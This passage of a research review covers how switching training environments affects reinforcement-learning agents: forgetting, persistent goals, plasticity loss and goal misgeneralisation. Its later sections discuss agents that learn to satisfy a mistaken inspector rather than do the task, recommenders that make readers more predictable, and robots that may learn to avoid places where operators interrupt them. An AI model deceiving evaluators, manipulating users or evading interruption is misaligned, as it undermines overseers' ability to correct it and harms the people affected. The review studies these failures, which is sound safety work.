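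When the parking angle changed only after long phases, PPO largely lost its ability to park in perpendicular spaces soon after moving to diagonal ones. By the end, its success rate on earlier tasks had fallen by about 90 percentage points on average. Drama, a model-based agent that trains a PPO policy inside its learned model, forgot just as abruptly. A third agent, SAC, kept its skill until about step 1.25 million because it continued to train on stored experience. When the angle changed with every attempt, all three agents reached roughly the success rates they achieved when trained on each angle alone.

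The networks had room for all four skills, so the long phases caused the forgetting. Penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, a standard remedy, reduced PPO's average loss to about 76 points at best. The experiment had no intermediate phase lengths, so it can't show at what length forgetting begins. It also used only three to five runs per agent.

The order of the tasks also mattered. When the agents started with parallel parking, which was hard for all of them, they later did worse at the easier angles than when they started with perpendicular parking. Parallel parking was hard partly because the reward penalised the car for facing one way, although either direction was acceptable. A badly designed reward in one environment can therefore impair learning in the next.

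### Some switches do far more damage than others

A few pairs of tasks can cause nearly all the forgetting, so the number of switches alone may not predict how much an agent forgets. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) examined 80 pairings of an old task with a new one on a set of robot-arm tasks. The worst five pairings lowered success on the old task by 20% on average, while the other 75 raised it by 0.1%. Forgetting happened abruptly when training switched from one task to the next, and it was most likely when the two tasks looked similar but needed different actions. A single switch between a warehouse and a simulation that looks the same but rewards something else could therefore cause more forgetting than many switches between environments that don't conflict in this way.

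Returning to an earlier task restores the skill that the overseer is watching, but may weaken others. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems one at a time by reinforcement learning. After training on later problems, the model solved the first in 11 of 16 attempts. Further training on that problem raised its score to 16 of 16, but its success on a family of problems related to the later ones fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. The theory of alternating projection predicts that such damage fades over many cycles, but this experiment tested only one return.

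The kind of training also affects how much an agent forgets in each phase. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, on language and simulated robot tasks. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same gain on the new task. Across both methods, forgetting correlated closely with how far training had shifted the model's output probabilities. This fits Nisioti and colleagues' explanation, since a longer phase gives a policy more time to move away from where it started. It also suggests that an agent could forget more by learning from imitation during a takeover than by learning from reward for the same length of time.

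### What remains when a task keeps coming back

Most early experiments on forgetting trained a network on each task only once, whereas overseers usually return an agent to earlier environments. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) studied recurring tasks in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained an image classifier on five kinds of object, then on a series of unrelated tasks with scrambled pixels. In some runs, they returned to the first task every five tasks.

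Between visits to the first task, the network's accuracy on it collapsed completely. Yet after one pass through that task's training data, the network performed much better than it would have if it had lost everything. This ability to relearn faded slowly during the unrelated tasks. It grew when the first task returned regularly, and grew faster when the task returned more often. A test given straight after a switch can therefore greatly overstate how much an agent has lost.

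In longer sequences, the benefit also appeared without retraining. Lesort and colleagues built 1,000 tasks from randomly chosen image classes, so that each class came back at a known average rate. Networks approached the accuracy of ordinary mixed training when classes returned often, and improved more slowly when they returned rarely. In a test with 100 classes, the network correctly identified over 40% of images from classes that recurred more than once in ten tasks, but almost none from classes that recurred less than once in a hundred tasks. Making the network 16 times as wide raised accuracy from about 15% to 32% on classes that came back once every ten to a hundred tasks. Larger agents may therefore tolerate longer absences from an environment.

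Lesort and colleagues also varied the amount of training per task, and an intermediate amount gave the best overall accuracy. With too little, the network hardly learned the current task, and with too much, it forgot more than it gained. Because they fixed the number of tasks, shorter phases also meant less total training, which may be why the shortest weren't best. When Nisioti and colleagues held total training fixed, shorter phases led to less forgetting.

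*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that a language model can partly recover lost performance on a task without training on it again. The model learned two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained on new ones. When the new biographies overlapped only with set B, recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered, and then declined slowly for the rest of training. When they overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined steadily from the start. A single measurement soon after a switch could therefore fall at the low point of a temporary dip.

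### Recovery before the switch

If environments repeat in a fixed order, a network can start to recover its performance in one of them before returning to it. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found this when they trained a language model with a billion parameters on 100 news articles. The model took ten training steps on each article and went through the set five times in the same order.

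During the second pass, the model's error on the first article rose as expected while it trained on the others, but peaked around article 60 and then fell. By the time that article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten since last training on it. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the order on every pass, the error kept rising until the article returned. From the second pass on, the average error on the next article was 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with a shuffled one.

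This early recovery was much weaker in a model with 160 million parameters than in one with 410 million, and it was strongest in the largest models. It occurred with as few as 10 articles and as many as 200. It also generally increased with the number of training steps per article, even though longer phases cause more forgetting in other experiments.

The model never saw two articles together, so it couldn't have learned from the text which one came next. Yang and colleagues found that its weights moved along a spiral, completing one turn per pass, so they came back near their earlier position shortly before each article returned. Neighbouring articles in the sequence also became linked. Training on one reduced the error on the next and, almost as much, on the previous one, so the model wasn't really forecasting. A small simulation reproduced the effect with two components, one that adapted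 quickly to each task and one that slowly drew neighbouring tasks together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why language models show the effect more strongly than other networks.

Nobody appears to have tested this in an agent that acts and earns rewards, so we can only infer what it means for scheduled oversight. Suppose the warehouse robot works in the aisles, then at the loading dock, then in several simulations, always in the same order. Towards the end of its time at the dock, its weights might already be drifting towards those it uses in the first simulation. It would then adapt faster after the switch, but it might also start behaving as if it were in the simulation while still working among people. Tests just before a scheduled switch would also show less forgetting of the next environment than tests in the middle of a phase.

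Hiding the clock from the robot wouldn't prevent this, because the drift in Yang and colleagues' models comes from the training sequence itself. Shuffling the order of environments should prevent it, though the robot would then be less ready for each switch. Irregular timing alone might not help. Yang and colleagues didn't test it, since they shuffled the order of the articles but never varied how long the model spent on each. An ordinary stop button alternates between two conditions, so there is no order to shuffle. Yang and colleagues also tested no cycle shorter than ten articles.

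## Do goals learned in one environment survive the next?

The experiments on forgetting measured how well agents still performed earlier tasks, which doesn't tell us what goals the agents had learned to pursue. A robot may forget the way to the loading dock and still drive towards anything that looks like one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one goal and then another, then had them choose between objects they had never had to choose between in training. The agents' choices still reflected the first goal, which also affected which new goals they acquired.

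### A choice that training never settled

Each agent sees an 8×8 maze as an image and moves one cell at a time. The maze contains a goal object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. The layout changes with every episode, but the goal stays the same throughout a training stage of 3 million steps.

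Brown and Young trained 12 agents from scratch with PPO, one for each combination of colour and shape. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects as a second goal, which produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total. Switching stages resembles an overseer moving a robot to a different job, because the agent keeps its weights and only the rewarded object changes.

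To find out what the agents pursued, the researchers placed two objects in a maze, ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first. They added one new colour and two new shapes to the familiar ones, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. This tested the agents' learned goals out of distribution, because they had previously seen only one object at a time and had not been rewarded for preferring one object over another.

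An agent's 276 choices could have contradicted one another. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score that works like a chess rating. If objects A and B have scores *V_A* and *V_B*, the agent should choose A with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

so a lead of 200 points means choosing A about 76% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. That average covers 298 agents, because the researchers also trained 190 with worthless extra objects in some of their mazes. Since 24 scores capture most of what an agent does in 276 situations, its preferences are fairly consistent, and we can reasonably call them goals.

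### What the second stage changes

One agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds at the end, although neither had earned it any reward for 3 million steps. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in matched agents that had never trained on it. Agents that had trained on more features also pursued more kinds of object.

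When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already heads for red things will reach the red cross whatever its shape, so it learns little about crosses from the reward.

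Overseers could easily miss this. Reward often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but for some agents it never fell, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Someone watching only the reward would think such an agent had fully switched to the new goal, when it was still chasing red objects.

The order of goals matters when they share a feature. In those cases, crosses often scored much lower if they appeared in the second goal than in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

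Shapes also generally gained value more easily than colours. Crosses were the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. Earlier research had found a preference for shape in convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network used here, so agents built on other types of network might favour other features.

### Goals as a sum of features

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It describes an agent with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. An object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises or lowers those values until the goal reaches a target value.

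Let *w* hold the ten numbers, and let φ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the goal's features. In mazes with a single object, a completed training stage changes *w* to

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^{2}}\;S^{\top}\phi$$

Here 1/τ is the target value. The matrix *S* determines how easily each feature gains value and how much learning about one feature spills over to others. The same 57 fitted numbers apply to all 298 agents: τ, a common starting value and the entries of *S*.

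The top of the fraction is the gap between the goal's target value and its current value. If familiar features already supply most of the target, a new feature can gain little. Brown and Young point out that this resembles a classic model of animal conditioning, which predicts the same blocking effect. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that comes on with the tone.

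The update to *w* is the same projection step that Evron and colleagues used to study forgetting, applied to goals instead of predictions.

The researchers compared their model with simpler ones. The error in the table measures how far the predicted choices are from the observed ones, and zero would be a perfect match.

| Model | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents only | Preferred object predicted |
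|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 88% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77% |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The model that uses only the last stage does clearly worse, so an agent's earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages makes a model barely worse by comparison, partly because order can make little difference for most of the agents. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the main experiment, 48 had goals with no common feature and eight trained on the same object twice, which leaves only 40 with a partial overlap. Order could still have a large effect on those 40 even though the average difference is small. Brown and Young also accept that their model may not fully capture the effect of order.

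### What repeated switching would do

By repeating the projection step, we can work out what the model implies for an agent that overseers keep moving between two environments. Suppose one environment rewards a red cross and the other a red ring. For simplicity, assume that all features gain value equally easily, with no spillover, and that every value starts at zero with a target of 1. Each stage then splits the remaining gap equally between the goal's two features.

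| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Then red ring | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Then red cross | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Then red ring | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Endless alternation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After the first stage, the red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so the second stage adds only 0.5, split equally between red and the ring. An agent trained only on the red ring would value red at 0.5, the cross at 0 and the ring at 0.5. One switch therefore reproduces all the main findings: the cross keeps its value, and red ends up with more value and the ring with less than they would have without the first stage.

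With more switches, the value of red, the feature that the environments share, approaches 2/3, and the value of each shape approaches 1/3. Each switch halves the remaining distance to these values. An agent that started with the red ring would end up with the same values, so repeated switching removes the effect of order.

This agent's uninterrupted twin trained only on the red cross and values red and crosses at 0.5 each. Both agents value the red cross at 1, so they would behave alike in the environment where the twin trained. The difference appears only in other environments. Given a black cross and a red ring, the twin is indifferent, while the other agent values the red ring at 1 and the black cross at 1/3.

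The switching rate affects how quickly the values settle but not where they end up. If each phase is too short for the values to adjust fully to the current environment, they approach the same point over more switches. This holds even if one environment takes up only a tenth of the training. When total training is limited, frequent switching should therefore make the final values depend less on which environment came first. This assumes that one set of values can satisfy both environments, as it can here.

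Repeated switching doesn't erase what the agent learned beforehand. Suppose the agent had first trained on a black cross, which would leave black and crosses at 0.5 each. Alternating between the red cross and the red ring would then leave red, black, crosses and rings all at 0.5. Red, the shared feature, would no longer be valued above the others, however many times the overseers switched.

The result also depends on how salient the features are. With the saliencies that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, rather than equal ones, red ends at 0.60 and each shape at 0.40. If the environments instead share the cross and differ in colour, one red and one black, the cross ends at 0.89 and each colour at 0.11. Switching between environments that share a highly salient feature could therefore produce an agent that pursues little else.

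These figures for repeated switching come from the model, and nobody has observed them in an agent. Brown and Young tested at most two stages, with one network architecture, one algorithm and one random seed per agent. Their switches changed the goal, whereas many oversight switches interrupt an agent or move it without changing what it should pursue. The model also treats an agent's hundredth stage like its first, ignoring any decline in the network's ability to learn.

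### When the network itself learns less

In this model, old values block new ones because the old ones already earn the reward. A network that has lost plasticity, by contrast, still makes errors but can't correct them as well as a new network could. Both problems make an agent keep what it learned early in training, and Brown and Young regard their findings as consistent with loss of plasticity. But reward recovered quickly after many of their switches, which suggests that their agents could still learn, so blocking seems the better explanation for those results.

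In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that agents tend to overfit their first experiences in a way that damages later learning. They called this tendency primacy bias. They used the SAC algorithm to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one condition, the agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

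In another test, an agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly, but a new network given its stored experience learned quickly, so the later data did not cause the poor learning. An overseer who lets a robot rehearse its first hour in a simulation thousands of times may therefore do more lasting harm than one would expect from the number of switches.

PPO agents can also lose plasticity. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained them to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes. In one condition, the agents moved to 100 new mazes in each round, although the task and the kind of maze never changed. Agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents whose weights the researchers reset before each round. Switching environments can therefore weaken an agent's ability to learn even when the reward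 stays the same.

One possible cause is that parts of the network become inactive. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a unit dormant if its average activity is at or close to zero compared with the rest of its layer. When they trained an image classifier and repeatedly shuffled the correct labels, the number of dormant units jumped at every shuffle, whereas it fell when the labels stayed fixed. Dormant units tended to stay dormant, and a network with many of them learned a new target less well than a fresh network.

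Changes in a network's inputs seemed to matter less than changes in the outputs it was trained to produce. Dormant units still accumulated when Sokar and colleagues trained an agent on a fixed set of past experience, but not when they also fixed the learning targets. By this measure, an overseer who changes the reward may do more damage than one who changes the surroundings. The jewel maze results show that new surroundings can also do harm, though new mazes also change the values an agent has to learn.

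### Temporary changes with permanent effects

An agent may look fully recovered after a switch and still generalise worse. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers for 2,500 passes through a set of photographs, altering the data during the first 1,000 passes and using the normal data for the rest.

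| Data during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Some labels random, redrawn on every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few images, with more added gradually | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The final training errors were almost identical, so the harm was detectable only on new images. Training on a small sample first did the most harm, even though every label in it was correct.

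Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses features it has already learned if they are good enough, even when better ones are available. They tested this by varying how useful the early features were for the final task. Nearly useless features did little lasting harm, apparently because the network replaced them. Moderately useful features did the most harm. Training in a rough simulation of the warehouse might therefore have a more lasting effect on a robot than training on a completely unrelated task.

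Partial overlap also caused the most trouble in the maze experiments and in the robot-arm experiments on forgetting. But these are different effects, and Igl and colleagues measured accuracy, not goals.

Making a switch gradual may help. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a network on a series of tasks, each with new random labels for the same images. With abrupt changes, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance within about 50 tasks. When they blended each task into the next in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed close to perfect. Overseers could similarly mix a growing share of the new job into a robot's training, although an emergency stop can't be gradual. The harm Igl and colleagues found came partly from gradual changes, so blending may not always protect generalisation.

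### Nobody agrees on the cause

Researchers have proposed many explanations for loss of plasticity, and each has exceptions. Dormant units are the most intuitive explanation, but Igl and colleagues argue that they can't be the main reason for the poorer generalisation in their experiments. A network full of dormant units should have done poorly after learning useless features, but theirs did well. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) also reports lasting sensitivity to early problems in linear networks, whose units have no threshold below which they stop responding.

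Large weights may also impair learning. Juliani and Ash found that large weights and dead units both correlated with poorer learning. Once they accounted for several measures together, the number of dead units no longer predicted performance in the training mazes, though it still predicted performance in new ones. These correlations may not hold elsewhere. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) describes learning problems in which the same measure, such as weight size, correlates with better learning in one case and worse learning in another.

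Earlier research by Marcel Hussing and colleagues instead attributes primacy bias to value estimates that grow out of control early in training, when the agent has tried few actions. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) discusses this research and reports its own experiments with noisy sensors and motors. Plasticity fell most in the early stages, but unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure in the hardest settings.

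Plasticity loss may have no single cause. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) identifies several independent mechanisms, so blocking one can leave the others active. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) shows that none of the earlier explanations covers every setting it examines, and offers another. The question was still open in October 2026, when Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the causal mechanisms "have not been clearly identified". They found that the extent of the loss in PPO also depends on how widely the policy spreads its actions.

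This uncertainty matters because a remedy can work in one setting and fail in another. Nikishin and colleagues improved several agents by periodically resetting all or part of their networks while keeping their stored experience. For one agent that learned Atari games, they reset only the final layer. Resetting the final layer didn't help Juliani and Ash's PPO agents, but methods that kept pulling the weights back towards their starting values did.

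### Why a late correction may take less well

Suppose designers want a robot to pursue crosses but mistakenly start it in an environment that rewards red rings. When they notice, they move it to one that rewards red crosses. In the three-feature example, the robot then values crosses at 0.25. If it had trained on red crosses first, it would have valued them at 0.5 and kept that value through later training on red rings. Switching back and forth after the mistake raises the value of crosses to 1/3 but no further.

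The choice of corrective environment matters as much as its timing. If the designers used black crosses instead, the robot's value for crosses would reach 0.5 in one stage, because nothing it already valued would earn the reward. But it would still value red rings as highly as before, because the correction wouldn't involve them.

The maze experiments support this for overlapping goals, but they don't directly test the timing of a correction. Every first stage lasted 3 million steps, so we can't tell whether a correction after 300,000 steps would have worked better. The projection model implies that the timing would make no difference once the first goal had reached its target value. If loss of plasticity is also involved, a correction should work less well the longer it is delayed.

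Image classifiers provide some evidence of such a deadline. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes networks that trained on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the final error was much higher, up to three times the normal level. There was no deadline for networks that started with upside-down pictures or consistently swapped labels instead. A wrong reward might resemble swapped labels more than blur if the agent has learned to recognise the right things but responds to them wrongly. In that case, a late correction could still succeed.

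Large networks may also adapt better to a switch. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained image classifiers on random labels, then trained them mostly on the real task for four times as many updates. The small networks stopped reproducing most of the random labels, but they still ended up worse than networks of the same size that had started with the real task. Early training can therefore have effects that outlast the behaviour it taught. The difference in performance almost vanished in sufficiently large networks.

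The same effect persisted in language models of up to a billion parameters, with larger models trained on more data. Reinforcement learning may not move a language model far from its early training either. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that models trained this way stay close to the features they learned in pretraining.

A larger network might not prevent blocking, however, because a large network that already earns the full reward by chasing red objects has no more error to learn from than a small one.

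Showing a network some of the later material from the start can reduce the problem. Harwani and Zheng replaced some ordinary updates with updates on examples from the later phase, and the networks then learned that phase better. The smallest text classifiers needed this replacement for 20% to 30% of updates, while larger ones needed it for fewer. If an overseer already knows where an agent will work later, this favours short early periods of training in that environment over one long phase at the end.

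If the designers discover the mistake only later, they could start again with a fresh network. Igl and colleagues trained new networks to copy an old one's outputs on the training data, and the copies generalised better than the original. Nobody appears to have tested whether this also removes an unwanted goal. In an environment that contains only red crosses, the copy could learn to pursue either red or crosses, depending on which feature is easier for it to learn.

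## Can switching environments improve what an agent learns to value?

An agent trained in a place that contains only red crosses may learn to pursue either red things or crosses, and more training there won't settle which. Switching to an environment that contains a blue cross and a red ring, and rewards only the cross, can settle it, because an agent that pursues red will do badly there until it changes what it pursues.

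In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call this problem goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both. They prove that if training in such an environment accepts any fully capable agent, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in other environments. The proof doesn't show how likely this is.

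People who watch an agent to work out its goal face the same ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. The agent may want only x, or it may also place a smaller value on square y. Moving the walls can show which, for instance if the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can design environments freely needs only a few, because each doubling of the number of squares adds about the same small number of environments. Training is harder because it has to change the agent's goal as well as reveal it.

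### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

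The agent had seen many different layouts, because software generated each level. A follow-up named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), used 100,000 training levels and got the same result. When the coin was placed randomly, the agent still collected it in 59% of levels, but mostly because the coin was in its way. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

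The agent needed variety in the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the learned goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. But in a maze game where the cheese lay somewhere near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner unless that region was quite large. Similarly, moving a robot between a thousand warehouses won't teach it to look for the loading bay if the bay is always by the north door.

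### Choosing environments by regret

We call a level *telling* if an agent that pursues the wrong goal may lose reward there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when telling levels are rare. In one task, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 mazes. If we ignore discounting, a mouse that seeks cheese earns an average reward of 1, and a mouse that seeks the corner earns 0.99. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score could produce either mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the corner-seeking mouse may earn nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved the general result for rewards scaled between 0 and 1. An agent can pass training while pursuing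 the wrong goal if the share of levels that distinguish it from the right goal is no larger than the shortfall in score that training tolerates.

They propose choosing levels by regret, which is the difference between the best score possible in a level and the score the agent gets. For a policy π in level θ,

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where *V* is the expected discounted reward. The corner-seeking mouse has these scores:

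| Maze | Best possible score | Mouse's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the overseer always picks the maze with the highest regret, this mouse gets the second kind every time. Its average regret rises from 0.01 to 1, so it no longer looks like a good agent. Picking the mazes with the lowest scores would be less useful, since it could fill the training with mazes where the cheese is walled off.

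Minimax regret training tries to minimize an agent's highest regret in any level, where regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose highest regret is within 0.02 of the minimum is also within 0.02 of the best average score on any mix of the same levels. For example, an agent that can see the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every maze, so the minimum is 0. An agent within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in each maze, so its average regret is also at most 0.02.

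The proof assumes that the overseer can train the agent in telling levels and that the reward there is correct. But the reward can be wrong when a person supplies it. Suppose one robot wants boxes on the shelves and another wants an inspector to believe they are there. The two behave differently only where the inspector is wrong, and there the inspector rewards the second robot. Friedl and colleagues proved a version of this for agents that answer questions. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent ends up giving the answers the evaluator would accept.

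### Random variation against regret in three tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three gridworlds, varying the share of telling levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The first was the corner maze. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. Most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but telling levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting them all wasted time.

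Under random variation, the agent trained on a new batch of levels each round. It still learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless about 10% of levels were telling, although about 1% was enough in the dish task. Levels changed constantly in all these runs, so the difference came from the mix of levels, and a high switching rate did not by itself protect the agent's goal.

The researchers compared this with two methods based on regret. One replayed stored levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other also created new levels by slightly editing stored ones. In the corner task, both methods led the agent to learn the right goal when only 1% of levels were telling. When the software calculated regret exactly, the editing method did so in all three tasks, even with 1 telling level in 100,000.

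Exact regret can rarely be calculated because it requires knowing the best possible score, so the practical version used the best score the agent had ever achieved in that level. If the agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, opening one again gives an estimated regret of 0, although the true regret is 2. This error was a serious problem in the key task, where the agent rarely reached a high score by chance in the telling levels. The editing method then did worse than random variation. The replay method was also limited because it could reuse a telling level only after one had appeared.

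*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a better estimate of regret for tasks where calculating it exactly is impractical. *SPADE* (2026) estimates regret for language models by comparing their scores with and without a hint. A model that solves a task 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it has an estimated regret of 0.5. The estimate can be negative if the hint misleads the model, which happened with smaller models. However, *SPADE* uses regret to find tasks that improve reasoning, not to separate goals.

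The mice in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mixed runs could encounter telling levels from the start. An overseer who adds such levels later may also have to overcome a goal the agent has already learned, since Brown and Young found that such goals can persist through a second stage of training.

### A better goal but worse beliefs

Choosing environments by regret can distort what an agent believes about the world. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains mostly on icy roads because they are difficult. The car may learn to assume that ice is common and drive slowly in good weather. The extra practice wouldn't cause this error if the car could see the ice, because the car could then drive differently on each kind of road.

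In one experiment, an agent crossed up to eight rooms and then had to eat an apple or a banana without knowing which was correct. A correct apple earned 3 and a correct banana earned 10. The apple was correct 70% of the time, so always choosing it was worth 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana was worth 3. The apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than 77% of the time. Regret-based selection kept changing how often each fruit was correct, so the best choice kept changing, and agents trained this way did worst. With the apple's share fixed at 70% and regret determining only the room layouts, agents learned to solve more complex layouts.

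Jiang and colleagues also trained agents to drive on tracks with invisible ice. Agents trained with regret-based selection encountered less ice than those trained with random variation, probably because clear tracks offered higher scores and therefore more regret. On tracks with a realistic amount of ice, they scored 543, compared with 581 for random variation, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then kept the selected tracks but replaced the outcome of each training step with one drawn from the realistic odds of ice, given what the agent had seen so far. Agents trained with this correction scored 616. On tracks with 40% ice cover, they scored 195, compared with 95 for random variation and 43 for the uncorrected method. The correction requires a simulator that can return to an exact state. It also requires the true odds, which an overseer preparing a robot for rare emergencies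 may not have.

### Moving learners on before they can profit

Switching can also remove a learner's incentive to influence its future inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by learning to predict better or by making its readers easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. They propose *context swapping*, in which several learners rotate through copies of an environment, moving as often as every step. A learner that changes one copy for later benefit has left before the benefit arrives, so another learner gets it.

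They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In this game, defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but reduces the next reward by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent was meant to ignore the future and defect. Cooperation was a sign that the effect on later rewards had shaped its behaviour anyway.

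Ordinary learners defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. Large groups then often learned to cooperate, even though each learner's own algorithm still ignored the future. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its original level. However, cooperation remained as high as 20% in a group of ten learners when replacement happened after every step.

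Q-learning sometimes failed without any such selection. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly received −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so cooperating could look at least as good as defecting. From a starting point chosen to bring out the problem, 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated. None did with context swapping, because each agent then faced the consequences of another agent's previous move.

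The switching rate matters because the learner has to leave an environment before it can benefit from what it did there. Moving a robot once a day won't stop it from benefiting from actions that help it within an hour. But frequent moves also shorten the agent's planning horizon. A robot that changes environments at every step has no reason to sort boxes now so that it can load them faster later.

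Context swapping failed in a simulated news service. The 20 copies of the service started with the same readers, but the readers' interests and loyalty changed differently in each copy. With population-based training, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readers changed. Without that training, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable once environments have diverged, because the best behaviour may then differ between them. Overseers who rotate robots between real warehouses could have the same difficulty.

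### Switches that an agent brings on itself

Designers choose levels that help distinguish one goal from another, and they rotate learners on a fixed schedule. But operators usually interrupt a robot because something has gone wrong. The robot's behaviour then helps determine when a switch occurs, so an interruption can count as an auto-induced shift, although Krueger and colleagues don't discuss this case. Depending on its learning rule, the robot may learn to avoid places where people stop it.

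Like interruption, regret-based selection responds to the agent's mistakes, but the agent finishes the level, the resulting reward counts, and the same level may come up again. An interruption often ends the attempt just when the outcome would have shown the agent that its goal was wrong.

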